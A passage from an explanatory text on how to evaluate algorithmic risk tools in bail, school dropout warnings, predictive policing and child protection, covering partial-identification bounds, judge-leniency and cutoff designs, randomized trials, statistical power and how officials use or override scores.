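Suppose judges hear the cases of 100 people and release 60 of them, and police later rearrest 12 of the 60. If the judges had released everyone, the number of rearrests would depend on the other 40. It would be 12 if none of them got into trouble and 52 if all of them did, so the rearrest rate under full release lies somewhere between 12% and 52%. In symbols, let m be the share of all defendants who went free and were rearrested, d the share detained, and u the unknown rate at which police would have rearrested the detained people. The rate under full release is then

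m + du

which here is 0.12 + 0.40u, with u anywhere from 0 to 1. The range is as wide as the share of people detained. Unlike a margin of error, it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. A million cases with the same proportions would leave the same 40 points open.

An evaluator can narrow the range only by assuming something about u.

| Assumption about the detained people | Rearrest rate under full release | What has to be true |
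|---|---|---|
| None | 12% to 52% | Nothing |
| Same risk as the released people (20%) | 20% | Judges saw no sign of risk that the records omit |
| At least as risky as the released people | 20% to 52% | Judges can tell risky people from safe ones |
| At least as risky, but no more than twice as risky | 20% to 28% | Somebody has chosen the right limit |

The single figure of 20% comes from the assumption that is hardest to defend. Matching people on recorded characteristics would not justify that assumption, because a judge may have detained someone over a prosecutor's remark that never entered the database. The limit of twice the risk is a guess that the data can't confirm. Assuming that judges detain riskier people on average looks much safer, though evidence from one American city casts doubt on even that.

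### Judges with different release rates

Many courts assign cases to judges by rota, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have detained, which lets researchers observe how those people behave. If one judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show how defendants as a whole behave when released. If no judge does, researchers extrapolate. For example, if police rearrest 14% of the people released by judges with a 70% release rate, and 16% of those released by judges with a 90% release rate, a straight line through the two points gives 17% at full release.

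Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this approach to 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Every judge saw a risk assessment that recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. Their release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. The researchers counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. Extrapolating to full release gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the people the judges released.

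Taken at face value, these figures mean the detained people were safer than the released ones. The difference is only slightly larger than the standard error of the extrapolation, so it could be due to chance. But if judges were good at detaining the riskiest people, defendants released by strict judges should have behaved better than those released by lenient ones, and the study found no such pattern.

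The study's main aim was to test whether the judges' overrides improved on the algorithm. For each judge, the researchers calculated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Some of those defendants had been in jail, so the researchers extrapolated again, this time using only people with scores below the relevant cutoff. They found that the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, although this figure has a standard error of 14 points.

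These results depend heavily on the comparison between judges. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98% under worst-case bounds. The extrapolation seems less of a problem. When Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and used worst-case bounds beyond that, the share was still at least 87%. At the lower scores, at least one judge had usually released everybody.

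Other assumptions are harder to check. The design assumes that judges are assigned at random within a given shift and period, and the recorded characteristics of defendants fit this. It also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in that city requires this, but a judge who detained people for some other reason would appear unskilled. Finally, it assumes that judges affect defendants' behaviour only by choosing whom to release. This is doubtful, because the better-performing judges were also much more likely to order counselling or treatment for addiction. If those orders prevented misconduct, part of the judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release came from the orders instead.

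The city also can't learn from the study whether adopting the tool was a good idea. All 62 judges saw the risk assessment, so there was no group working without it.

### Students on either side of a cutoff

Many tools convert a score into a label at a fixed cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff are almost identical except for the label, so a sudden jump in outcomes at that point measures the label's effect. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, can also show whether a label changes decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

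*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used this design to evaluate Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The system used more than 40 characteristics to estimate each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. Schools know who graduated, so outcomes are not missing as they are for detained defendants. But nobody can observe whether a student labelled high risk would have graduated if labelled moderate risk instead.

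The system ranked students well. About 97% of those with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. To find out whether the label helped, the researchers used the rule that assigned it. A student was high risk if the predicted chance of graduating, plus an error allowance that was usually about 0.03, came to less than 0.785. Call that sum s, and let H be 1 for students below the cutoff and 0 for the rest. Among students within 0.01 of the cutoff, the researchers fitted

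graduation = α + τH + γ(s − 0.785) + βH(s − 0.785)

This fits a separate straight line on each side of the cutoff, and τ is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. They did the same at the boundary between low and moderate risk.

| Change of label | Students near the cutoff | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
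| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

These results are inconclusive. A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is roughly the difference between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation, but the interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 10 points. The study began with about 215,000 students, and fewer than 1% were close enough to the high-risk cutoff to be included in the estimate. Doubling the width of the window around the cutoff reduced the estimate to 2.4 points, with an interval from −2.5 to +7.3. A wider window makes the estimate more precise because it includes more students, but the students on either side of the cutoff are less alike.

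The design seems sound. Scores did not bunch on one side of the cutoff, as they might if staff had manipulated them, and the students on each side had similar backgrounds. However, the estimate applies only to students near the cutoff, not to those at greatest risk. It is also an estimate of the label's effect, which may differ from the effect of the whole system. The system produced a score as well as a label, and a counsellor who looked at the scores would have treated two students with almost equal scores alike. The system could then have helped both students without producing a jump at the cutoff.

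Even a clear jump would not have shown what worked. The state recommended that schools deal with high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no set guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what they did in response.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could do without individual scores whether or not the labels help. They built one model that used only information about schools and districts, and another that also used information about each student. Among the 11% of students the school-level model ranked as riskiest, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for the individual model. If extra help adds about five percentage points to the chances of any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping either group would produce the same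 number of additional graduates.

That conclusion depends on the help working equally well for both groups, which the study did not test. The two lists contain different students, and those on the school-level list had better attendance and higher test scores. The researchers suggest that these students might respond better to help, but the opposite is also possible. The usefulness of a list depends on how many of the people on it would benefit, as in the example by Schuler and colleagues of two equally accurate hospital models.

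### Showing the score at random

Showing a score to judges in some cases and withholding it in others is a more direct way to learn what it does. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The recommendations therefore influenced judges, but the decisions could have become better or worse. Even in a randomized trial, nobody observes what the detained people would have done if released.

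Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a trial can still measure whether the score reduced mistakes. They count two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and imposing bail on someone who would not have committed one. Suppose a trial has 100 defendants in each group, and everyone who has bail imposed stays in jail.

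| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, not rearrested | 48 | 53 |
| Released, rearrested | 12 | 13 |
| Detained | 40 | 34 |
| Detained needlessly | N − 48 | N − 53 |

Here N is the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows N, but because chance decided who went into which group, it should be about the same in both. The judges with the score therefore detained five fewer people needlessly, whatever N is. They also released one more person whom police rearrested. Let ℓ be the harm of a needless detention relative to the harm of a release that ends in rearrest. The change in total harm is

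1 − 5ℓ

If the two mistakes are equally bad, ℓ is 1 and the score has prevented a net four mistakes. If a needless detention is less than a fifth as bad as a release that ends in rearrest, the score has made decisions worse. The one and the five come from the trial, but the value of ℓ is a moral and political judgement.

The trial also narrows the earlier bounds a little. The judges who had the score released more people, and data from their group alone put the rearrest rate if everyone were released between 13% and 47%. The same range applies to the other group, apart from chance differences between the two.

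### Why the algorithm alone is harder to assess

The same paper compares three ways of deciding: a judge alone, a judge who sees the algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm alone. The algorithm never made the decision in the trial, but its recommendation is available for every case, so where the records allow it, researchers can check what would have happened if it had.

Suppose that, among the 100 defendants whose judges did not see the score, the algorithm would have detained 15 people whom the judges released, and that police rearrested four of those 15. Following the algorithm would have avoided four mistakes and added 11, a net increase of seven. Suppose it would also have released ten people whom the judges detained. Releasing them would have avoided ten mistakes if all ten had stayed out of trouble, or added ten if all had been rearrested. The algorithm would therefore have made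 between three fewer mistakes than the judges and 17 more. A larger trial would not narrow this, because the range comes entirely from the ten people with no recorded outcome.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the framework to interim data from the Dane County trial, covering 1,891 first arrests, or about 40% of the cases enrolled. The judges chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. Cash bail does not always lead to detention, because some people pay it and go free. Without the score, judges' decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. The trial's effect on rearrests and missed court dates is a separate estimate.

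When the judge and the algorithm disagreed, the algorithm was usually harsher. In those cases the judge had released the person, so the outcome was on record. This made the bounds tight enough to show that automatically following the algorithm would have led to substantially more needless cash bail. Llama 3, an older open-source language model, also did worse than the judges in this respect when given the same information.

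Whether the algorithm is worse than the judges overall depends on ℓ, which measures how bad needless cash bail is relative to a release followed by a new crime. The judges were clearly better if ℓ is at least 1.78, and the comparison was ambiguous below that. The algorithm was not clearly better at any value of ℓ between 0.01 and 100.

The Dane County finding and the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm can both be true, because the two studies covered different courts and tools and measured different things. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. The Dane County analysis evaluated the recommendations as issued, including how often they called for cash bail. An algorithm could rank defendants better than judges do and still make more mistakes because its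 cutoff is too strict.

The Dane County analysis has its own assumptions. One is that the score affects defendants only through the bail decision, which would not hold if a judge told a defendant their score and this changed the defendant's behaviour. Another is that seeing scores in some cases does not affect how a judge decides the others, the concern that Raji and Liu raised about randomizing single cases. The most debatable assumption is the definition of a mistake, which considers only what a person would do if released without a deposit. If someone would commit the same crime whether released without a deposit or after paying cash bail, the framework counts cash bail as the correct decision even though it would not prevent the crime.

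### Estimating the effect of a model that nobody has tried

Developers update their models more often than anyone can run trials. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, propose a way to bound a new model's effect using existing data. These data can come from an earlier trial of a different model or from records that predate any model.

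Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients from before it used any model. Eighty of the patients survived, and doctors later established which of the 100 had pneumonia. Developers run a new pneumonia model on the old records and find that it would have raised an alert for 20 patients, of whom 12 had pneumonia and eight did not.

| Patients | Number | Survived without the model | Possible survivors with it |
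|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 80 | 67 | 67 |
| Correct alert | 12 | 6 | 6 to 12 |
| False alert | 8 | 7 | 0 to 7 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 73 to 86 |

The method assumes that nothing changes when there is no alert, that a correct alert never makes a patient worse off, and that a false alert never makes a patient better off. It does not assume how much good or harm an alert does, so the worst and best possible outcomes set the only other limits on its effect.

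The more often a model raises alerts, the more cases fall into the uncertain rows. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a simulation based on Dane County defendants' records. They scored outcomes from 0 to 1, with higher values for defendants who came to court and a small penalty for imposing bail. With only data from before any model was used, the interval for a model that raised alerts for about 28% of defendants ran from 0.624 to 0.764, a width of 0.140. For a model that raised alerts for about 80%, it ran from 0.349 to 0.803, a width of 0.454. An earlier method, which did not account for whether alerts were correct, gave widths of 0.281 and 0.802, equal to the shares of defendants who would have triggered an alert.

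When the only data come from before any model was in use, the interval always includes the average outcome in the old records, as the range of 73 to 86 includes 80. A correct alert can only raise the upper limit, and a false alert can only reduce the lower limit. The method can therefore rule out a very large benefit or harm, but it can't establish whether the model would help at all.

Data from a trial of an earlier model can narrow the range further, because they show what happened when staff received similar alerts. In the simulation, adding a trial of the more cautious model reduced the width of the range for the model that alerts frequently from 0.454 to 0.331. This also assumes that people trust a more accurate model more, so that its correct alerts do at least as much good, and its false alerts at least as much harm, as those of a less accurate model.

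Critics could reasonably question all of these assumptions. A correct prediction can be harmful if it leads doctors to give up on a patient, as in the ECMO example. Staff may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance and check a patient less often, so withholding an alert can affect care too. The paper offers tests that can expose false assumptions by comparing average outcomes in trial data. Passing these tests doesn't prove the assumptions true, and the tests may miss harm to some patients if others benefit. The simulated intervals contained the true values, but the researchers programmed the simulated judges to respond to alerts by a simple rule and don't present this as a realistic model of a court.

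The method also requires data on which alerts were correct. A hospital can often establish this later from a firm diagnosis, but a court can't find out whether a detained defendant would have missed a hearing. The simulation included this outcome for every defendant. When the researchers hid it for defendants who had not been released without bail, the width of the interval for the model that rarely issued alerts rose from 0.140 to 0.204. The interval still contained the true value, but the missing outcomes violated the method's assumptions, so there is no guarantee that it would do so with real defendants.

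## Why real effects can be too small to detect

Even a randomized trial with good outcome records may fail to show whether a risk tool helped. The tool changes only some decisions, and many of those changes don't affect the outcome. The remaining effect can be real and worth having but far too small for the trial to detect.

### How an effect shrinks

Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases, and a risk tool leads judges to require bail in 100 cases where they would otherwise have released the person without payment. Most of those 100 people would behave the same way in either case. Some would stay out of trouble without bail, and others would commit a new crime despite it. If bail makes the difference for one person in 20, the tool stops five people from committing a new crime, or 0.5% of the 1,000. In general,

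effect on outcomes ≈ share of decisions changed × share of people whose outcome depends on the decision

which here is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, derive an exact formula for a tool's total effect. They sort defendants by the mildest bail decision that would prevent the bad outcome. Some people need no bail, and for others no amount would work. For everyone in between, the tool helps only if it raises the decision to the level that person needs. The total effect is the change in decisions among these responsive people, multiplied by their share of all defendants. It equals the intention-to-treat effect, the difference in outcomes between cases assigned to have the tool available and cases assigned not to, whether or not anyone used it.

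The approximate formula instead uses the change in decisions among all defendants, which is accurate if the tool changes decisions as often for responsive people as for everyone else. A tool that singled out responsive people could have a much larger effect. In the example, 50 of the 1,000 defendants respond to bail, and if all 50 were among the 100 whose decisions changed, the effect would be 5 percentage points instead of 0.5. But a risk score ranks people by how likely they are to get into trouble, and those who would offend whatever the judge decided also score high.

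The share of decisions changed has to be a net figure, because changes in opposite directions can offset each other. If the tool adds bail in 100 cases and removes it in 100 others, and bail affects whether one person in 20 in each group commits a new crime, the total number of new crimes stays the same.

### The bail trial in Dane County

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was large and carefully run, so it is a good test of how much this matters. It evaluated the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors covering age and criminal history. The tool scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags people at higher risk of violence. A second step combines these results with local policy to recommend bail and a level of supervision. Officials called commissioners decide at the first hearing after arrest whether to accept a signature bond (a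 signed promise to return to court) or require cash bail.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county divided hearings by case number. The commissioner received a printout of the scores and the recommendation if the number was even, and the software blocked staff from printing one if it was odd. The clerk usually read out the case number at the start of the hearing, so anyone in the courtroom could notice a mistake. The county randomized hearings this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and researchers followed each case for two years.

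Near the end of that period, the researchers asked one commissioner what he would say if the printout turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crime or time in jail. He said he would be "astonished". He believed the tool had improved his decisions.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Commissioners who saw the printout moved towards its recommendations, generally requiring cash bail more often for people with high scores and less often for people with low ones.

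| | Tool available | Tool not available |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond (score 5) | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail up to $500 (score 5) | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail (score 5) | 25% | 23% |
| New criminal activity (all cases) | 28% | 27% |

Signature bonds fell by 13 percentage points in this group, but new criminal activity did not fall in the trial as a whole. There were also no statistically significant differences in new violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

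Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the tool was poor at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County. Among those who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would get into trouble under one bail decision but not under another. The team is running trials of the tool elsewhere and plans to check whether both patterns recur.

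If the score is the problem, a better one might help. But if the 5% estimate is right, even a perfect score could not have reduced new crime by more than about five points through bail decisions. The 5% estimate also makes it more plausible that the score is poor. A good score can look poor if bail stops high-scoring people from missing court, but if hardly anyone responds to bail, it can't have hidden much of the score's accuracy.

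The 5% figure is uncertain. Using data from the trial's first year, Imai and colleagues estimated that bail could prevent 13% of defendants from missing a court date. Bail of up to $1,000 would be enough for 6% of defendants, and the other 7% would need a higher amount. Their method assumes that the data include everything that affected both the bail decision and the defendant's behaviour, but defence lawyers sometimes told the commissioner about a defendant's job or family, and the data did not include this information.

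### How many cases it would take

Multiplying the 13-point change in decisions by the 5% of people who respond to bail gives an expected fall in new crime of 0.65 percentage points. The number of cases needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is approximately the square of the 2.8 standard errors in a minimum detectable effect. With p₁ = 0.27 and p₂ = 0.2635, n is about 73,000.

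| Sample | Cases per group | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| First year of the trial | 1,131 | 5.2 points |
| Whole trial, if cases continued at the same rate | about 2,825 | 3.3 points |
| Sample needed for the expected effect | about 73,000 | 0.65 points |

The interim analysis covered 2,262 arrests from the first year, and at that rate the county would need about 65 years to collect enough cases. Greiner and colleagues rightly said the interim data were too limited for firm conclusions, but completing the trial could not have provided enough data either.

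This calculation is only an illustration, and several of its assumptions are generous. It applies the 13-point change to every case, although that figure comes only from people who scored 5. In the first-year data that Imai and colleagues analysed, commissioners gave signature bonds in 705 of 948 cases with the tool and 705 of 943 without it, so the overall share hardly changed. If the net change in decisions were a quarter as large, the expected effect would be 0.16 points. Each group would then need 16 times as many cases, or about 1.2 million, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect.

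The calculation also assumes that the same share of people respond to bail at every score, and that the tool works only through bail. But the tool also recommended levels of supervision, which could have had their own effects. The calculation treats cases as independent, although some people were arrested several times and could have hearings in both groups. The commissioner thought he had become better at guessing the scores without a printout, which would make the two groups more alike.

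Incomplete records also shrink the measured effect. For the interim report, the researchers had no data on arrests in other Wisconsin counties that did not lead to charges, or on arrests outside the state. If the records missed a tenth of new crimes in each group, a true fall of 0.65 points would appear as 0.59.

Researchers can recover some precision by excluding cases the tool was unlikely to affect. This is possible in Dane County because staff calculated scores in every case, including those without a printout. Suppose a quarter of defendants score 5 and the tool affects only decisions about them. Comparing the two groups at that score alone would reduce the required sample from 1.2 million cases per group to about 290,000, which is still far more than any county could provide.

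### No effect, or no large effect

The data support a weaker claim than Griffin and colleagues' conclusion that the tool "simply had no effect". If the full trial had about 5,650 independent cases, the 95% interval for the one-point difference in new crime runs from a fall of about 1.3 points to a rise of about 3.3. A large benefit, such as a fall of three or five points, is therefore very unlikely. But the interval includes the expected fall of 0.65 points, as well as no change and a moderate increase.

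A fall of 0.65 percentage points in a county with 2,262 cases a year would mean about 15 fewer people committing a new crime each year. The county would have to decide whether that reduction justifies the cost of running the tool.

The claim that the tool did no harm is also uncertain. In the first-year data, new violent crime followed 60 of the 948 hearings with the tool and 49 of the 943 without it. The difference is 1.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −1 to +3. The final analysis found no significant difference, but that doesn't rule out a small increase.

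According to MDRC (2023), the county made the scores available in all assessed cases from January 2020, four years before the final report. From then on, there were no new comparison cases to add to the trial.

### Predicted crime areas in Shreveport

The dilution formula also applies to policing, where a prediction can prevent a crime only if it sends officers somewhere they would not otherwise have gone and their presence there makes a difference. Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a predictive model in 2012. It divided the city into squares 400 feet wide and estimated the chance of a property crime in each over the next month. Three police districts, chosen at random within matched groups, received maps of the high-risk squares and overtime money to patrol them. Three other districts also ran special operations on overtime, but in places where crimes had recently clustered. Both groups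 had extra policing, so the trial compared two ways of choosing where to send it.

RAND compared the seven months of the trial with the same months a year earlier. Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district where police used the predictions and by about 24 in the comparison districts. The difference of 16 crimes has a standard error of 54, so a simple interval runs from about 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more. Each district had only about 300 crimes in total. An interval that allowed for having just six districts would be wider still. RAND estimated that crime would have had to fall by 30% for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the change.

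RAND gives two possible reasons for the result besides low statistical power. The districts may not have carried out the program properly, or the program itself may not work. There is some evidence for both. Police never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to just over 400 for the rest of the trial. The predicted squares changed little from month to month, and some officers who saw new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were. If the maps sent officers to much the same places as before, the first term in the dilution formula was close to zero.

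The two police commands also used the maps differently. In the two districts of the more active command, property crime fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts in the first four months. The drop was statistically significant, but RAND warns against reading much into it, because the researchers had run many tests and crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much several times in the previous five years. It is unclear from the trial whether the program worked at first and faded when the overtime ran out, or never worked.

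### Small squares in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia trial randomized 20 police districts, five to each of its four groups. Every day, software chose three squares in each district, each 500 feet wide. The property crime phase covered the 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. shift for about three months in 2015, and a later phase covered violent crime in the evening. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports a 31% reduction in property crime under marked patrol cars, with an interval from 73% less crime than in the comparison districts to 78% more. Briefing officers about the squares, or sending an unmarked car, made no noticeable difference.

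These percentages come from very small counts. In the five comparison districts, the squares and their immediate surroundings had 68 property crimes during the whole phase. If the marked-car districts would otherwise have had the same number, a 31% reduction would be 21 fewer crimes. The violent crime phase had only 24 crimes in the corresponding areas. Even if all districts were otherwise identical, patrols would have had to prevent roughly 70% of those crimes for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

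A benefit in the predicted squares is also hard to see in the crime figures for a whole district. Those squares accounted for about 14% of property crime in the comparison districts during that shift, so preventing 31% of the property crime in them would reduce a district's total for the shift by only about 4%.

The patrols were also often away from the squares. Observers rode along on 79 shifts in the property crime phase, and at least half of the cars they observed were in the target areas for less than four hours of the eight-hour shift. Officers sometimes left after making an arrest, and some cars broke down. The researchers counted every crime during the shift, whether or not a car was there, because a police department that adopted the program would face the same interruptions.

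### Clustering and spillover

The small number of crimes explains only part of the uncertainty in Philadelphia. If every crime were an independent event, 68 crimes in one group and 47 in the other would give an interval from about 52% less crime to no change. The published interval is much wider because the trial randomized districts instead of crimes. Districts differ in ways that last for months, and five quiet ones could end up in the same group by chance.

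This is called clustering. Statisticians describe its strength by the intraclass correlation, r, which measures how alike observations from the same cluster are. With m observations in each cluster, N observations provide about as much information as

N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. Five districts observed for 90 days give 450 district-days. If r is 0.05, they are worth about 83 independent observations. Doubling the trial to 180 days raises this only to 90, while doubling the number of districts raises it to 165.

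Randomizing individual squares would give more units, but a patrol would then also affect the squares used for comparison, a problem called spillover. Philadelphia has many one-way streets, so officers had to drive through neighbouring blocks to get around. If a patrol prevents three crimes in its own square and one in the comparison square next door, the measured difference is two crimes instead of three. If a burglar instead moves next door, the comparison square looks worse and the patrol looks more effective than it was. Randomizing whole districts keeps most spillover within one group but leaves very few units to compare.

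Spillover also makes it harder to decide where to count crimes. Ratcliffe and colleagues had planned to count only crimes inside the chosen squares. After seeing how officers moved, they added all the adjoining squares. This captured more crimes and any nearby benefit, but it also included many places that patrols only passed through. Effects can also spill over in time. In the eight hours after the marked patrols ended, the chance that an area had any property crime in a given week was an estimated 40% lower, though this result was not statistically significant either.

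### Larger areas

In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) investigate whether a different design would have worked. The title refers to a papal visit in September 2015 that took up police time and prevented a longer trial. Their analysis counts only crimes inside the three squares. At least one property crime occurred there on 3.3% of days in the comparison districts and 1.3% in the marked-car districts. This 60% reduction was not statistically significant. With 450 district-days in each group, it was the difference between about 15 days with a property crime and six.

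Researchers calculated the chance that each design would detect a 60% reduction, first with a standard formula and then by simulating trials with real crime data.

| Design | Chance of detection, formula | Chance of detection, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As carried out | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| 15 marked-car districts and 5 comparison districts | 24% | 36% |
| 46 districts instead of 10 | 32% | 63% |
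| Areas 5 times as large | 36% | over 99% |
| Areas 15 times as large | 85% | over 99% |

Running the trial for longer would not have helped, and even a city the size of London would have had too few districts. Enlarging the patrol areas was the only single change that gave an acceptable chance of detecting the effect. These figures are probably optimistic, because they use a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one. They also treat the observed 60% reduction as the true effect, although an estimate based on so few crimes could easily be far too large.

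The case for larger areas depends on two further assumptions, which Taylor and Ratcliffe acknowledge. The first is that crime rises in proportion to area, although each added square should contain less crime because the software picks the riskiest squares first. The second is that a single car remains as effective when it has 15 times as much ground to cover. The simulations suggest that a somewhat weaker effect could still be detected, since areas only five times as large would give an 84% chance of detecting a 35% reduction. A wider area also puts more residents under police scrutiny and changes the program being tested. The software's supposed advantage is that it can pick out a single block, which a trial of whole neighbourhoods would barely test.

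### Pooling trials and measuring decisions

Bail trials face fewer clustering problems, so combining several of them is more promising. Griffin and colleagues plan to report combined results from their trials of the same tool in different places. *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) describes an evaluation in two Iowa counties. Combining four trials the size of Dane County's would halve the minimum detectable effect, from 3.3 points to about 1.7. Detecting an effect of 0.65 points would take 26 such trials.

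The tool calculates its scores the same way everywhere, but each county writes its own rules for turning them into recommendations, and bail laws differ between states. A pooled estimate therefore averages several different programs. If the tool helps in some courts and does harm in others, adding more cases from the same few courts won't show what it would do in another court. The number of courts then limits what the evaluation can show, as the number of districts did in Philadelphia.

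A trial needs far fewer cases to detect a change in decisions than a change in final outcomes. Detecting the 13-point change in signature bonds takes about 230 people with a score of 5 in each group, while detecting the change in new crime that might follow takes 73,000 cases per group. A change in decisions doesn't show that anyone is better off, but researchers can combine it with separate evidence on the decision's effects, such as a trial of bail itself or of a treatment that an alert recommends. The combined estimate is only as reliable as the weaker of the two parts. In Dane County, the weaker part is the share of people who respond to bail. If that share were 13% instead of 5%, the expected effect would be 2.6 times as large.

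Checking whether a tool changes decisions is most useful as an early test, because a tool that works only by changing decisions can't improve outcomes if the decisions stay the same. Shreveport could have compared its maps of predicted crime with its ordinary crime maps before the trial began. If officers would have gone to the same blocks with either map, running the trial in more districts or for more months would not have produced a difference in crime.

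## When people change how they use the tool

Evidence that a tool changes decisions can go out of date. Officials may follow a new tool closely at first and then return to their old habits, or ignore it until they trust it. The dilution formula treats the share of decisions changed as a single number, but that share can depend on when researchers measure it.

Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Over the following months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020). The rise was larger among people the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson explained that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

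An evaluation that ended after a few months would have reported an effect of 13 points, while one that looked only at early 2016 would have reported less than 6.5. The effect on the number of people in jail was probably smaller than either figure, since some of these defendants would otherwise have paid bail. The cause of the decline is also uncertain. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) links it to fading support for the tool from the court bureaucracy. But the requirement applied to every judge in Kentucky, which left no comparison group in the state, and changes in the cases coming to court could account for part of the decline.

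### Why officials set scores aside

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and how judges used the scores depended partly on how rushed they were. One judge found the score most useful when he had hurried into court without reading the file. Another paid attention to very high and very low scores but learned little from those in the middle.

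Judges overrode scores when they thought the tool gave too much weight to something or left something out. One judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. The tool did not account for weapons, and months later Esthappan watched the same judge detain a defendant with a low score in a case involving a gun with an extended magazine.

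Judges also worried about publicity. Several feared being criticized for releasing someone who then hurt somebody, but they faced no similar criticism for detaining a person who would have been harmless. Judges in one county had a name for not wanting today's decision to put them in tomorrow's newspaper. A low score could also protect a judge from criticism for releasing a defendant, for example when the victim wanted the defendant locked up. The same tool might therefore make judges more lenient in a quiet month and have little influence after a notorious crime. Some statistical evidence supports this. Esthappan notes that Angelova and colleagues found that judges made harsh overrides more often after police arrested a released defendant from an unrelated case for a violent crime.

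The interviews are better evidence of judges' reasons than of how often each reason changes a decision, and people don't always accurately describe how they decide.

Some changes happen before the judge sees anything. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there calculate the scores and may override the tool's recommendation if they give the court a written reason. Officers also described influencing the inputs informally, sometimes without leaving a record. Even a simple item such as employment takes judgement. The Virginia tool counts people as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week, and one officer said he did not care whether the person paid tax on that work.

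Other defendants never get a score. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and officers in one area suspected that jail staff, to avoid arranging interviews, were falsely reporting that defendants had declined them. A public defender told Riley that a note saying a client had not cooperated could count against the client in court.

This makes override rates hard to interpret. If an officer changes the tool's recommendation to "detain" and the judge follows it, the court record shows agreement with the tool, although both rejected its original advice. An experiment in such a court can still give a valid estimate, but only of the tool's effect as those officers use it. A county with the same tool and different officers could get a different result.

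### A score available only in the morning

In a large county in the western United States, small teams of child protection staff meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect need a response. They can close a report, send it for a formal investigation, or choose a less intrusive family assessment. In December 2021 the county gave them a model that scores, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. Because of a software limitation, the team leader could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

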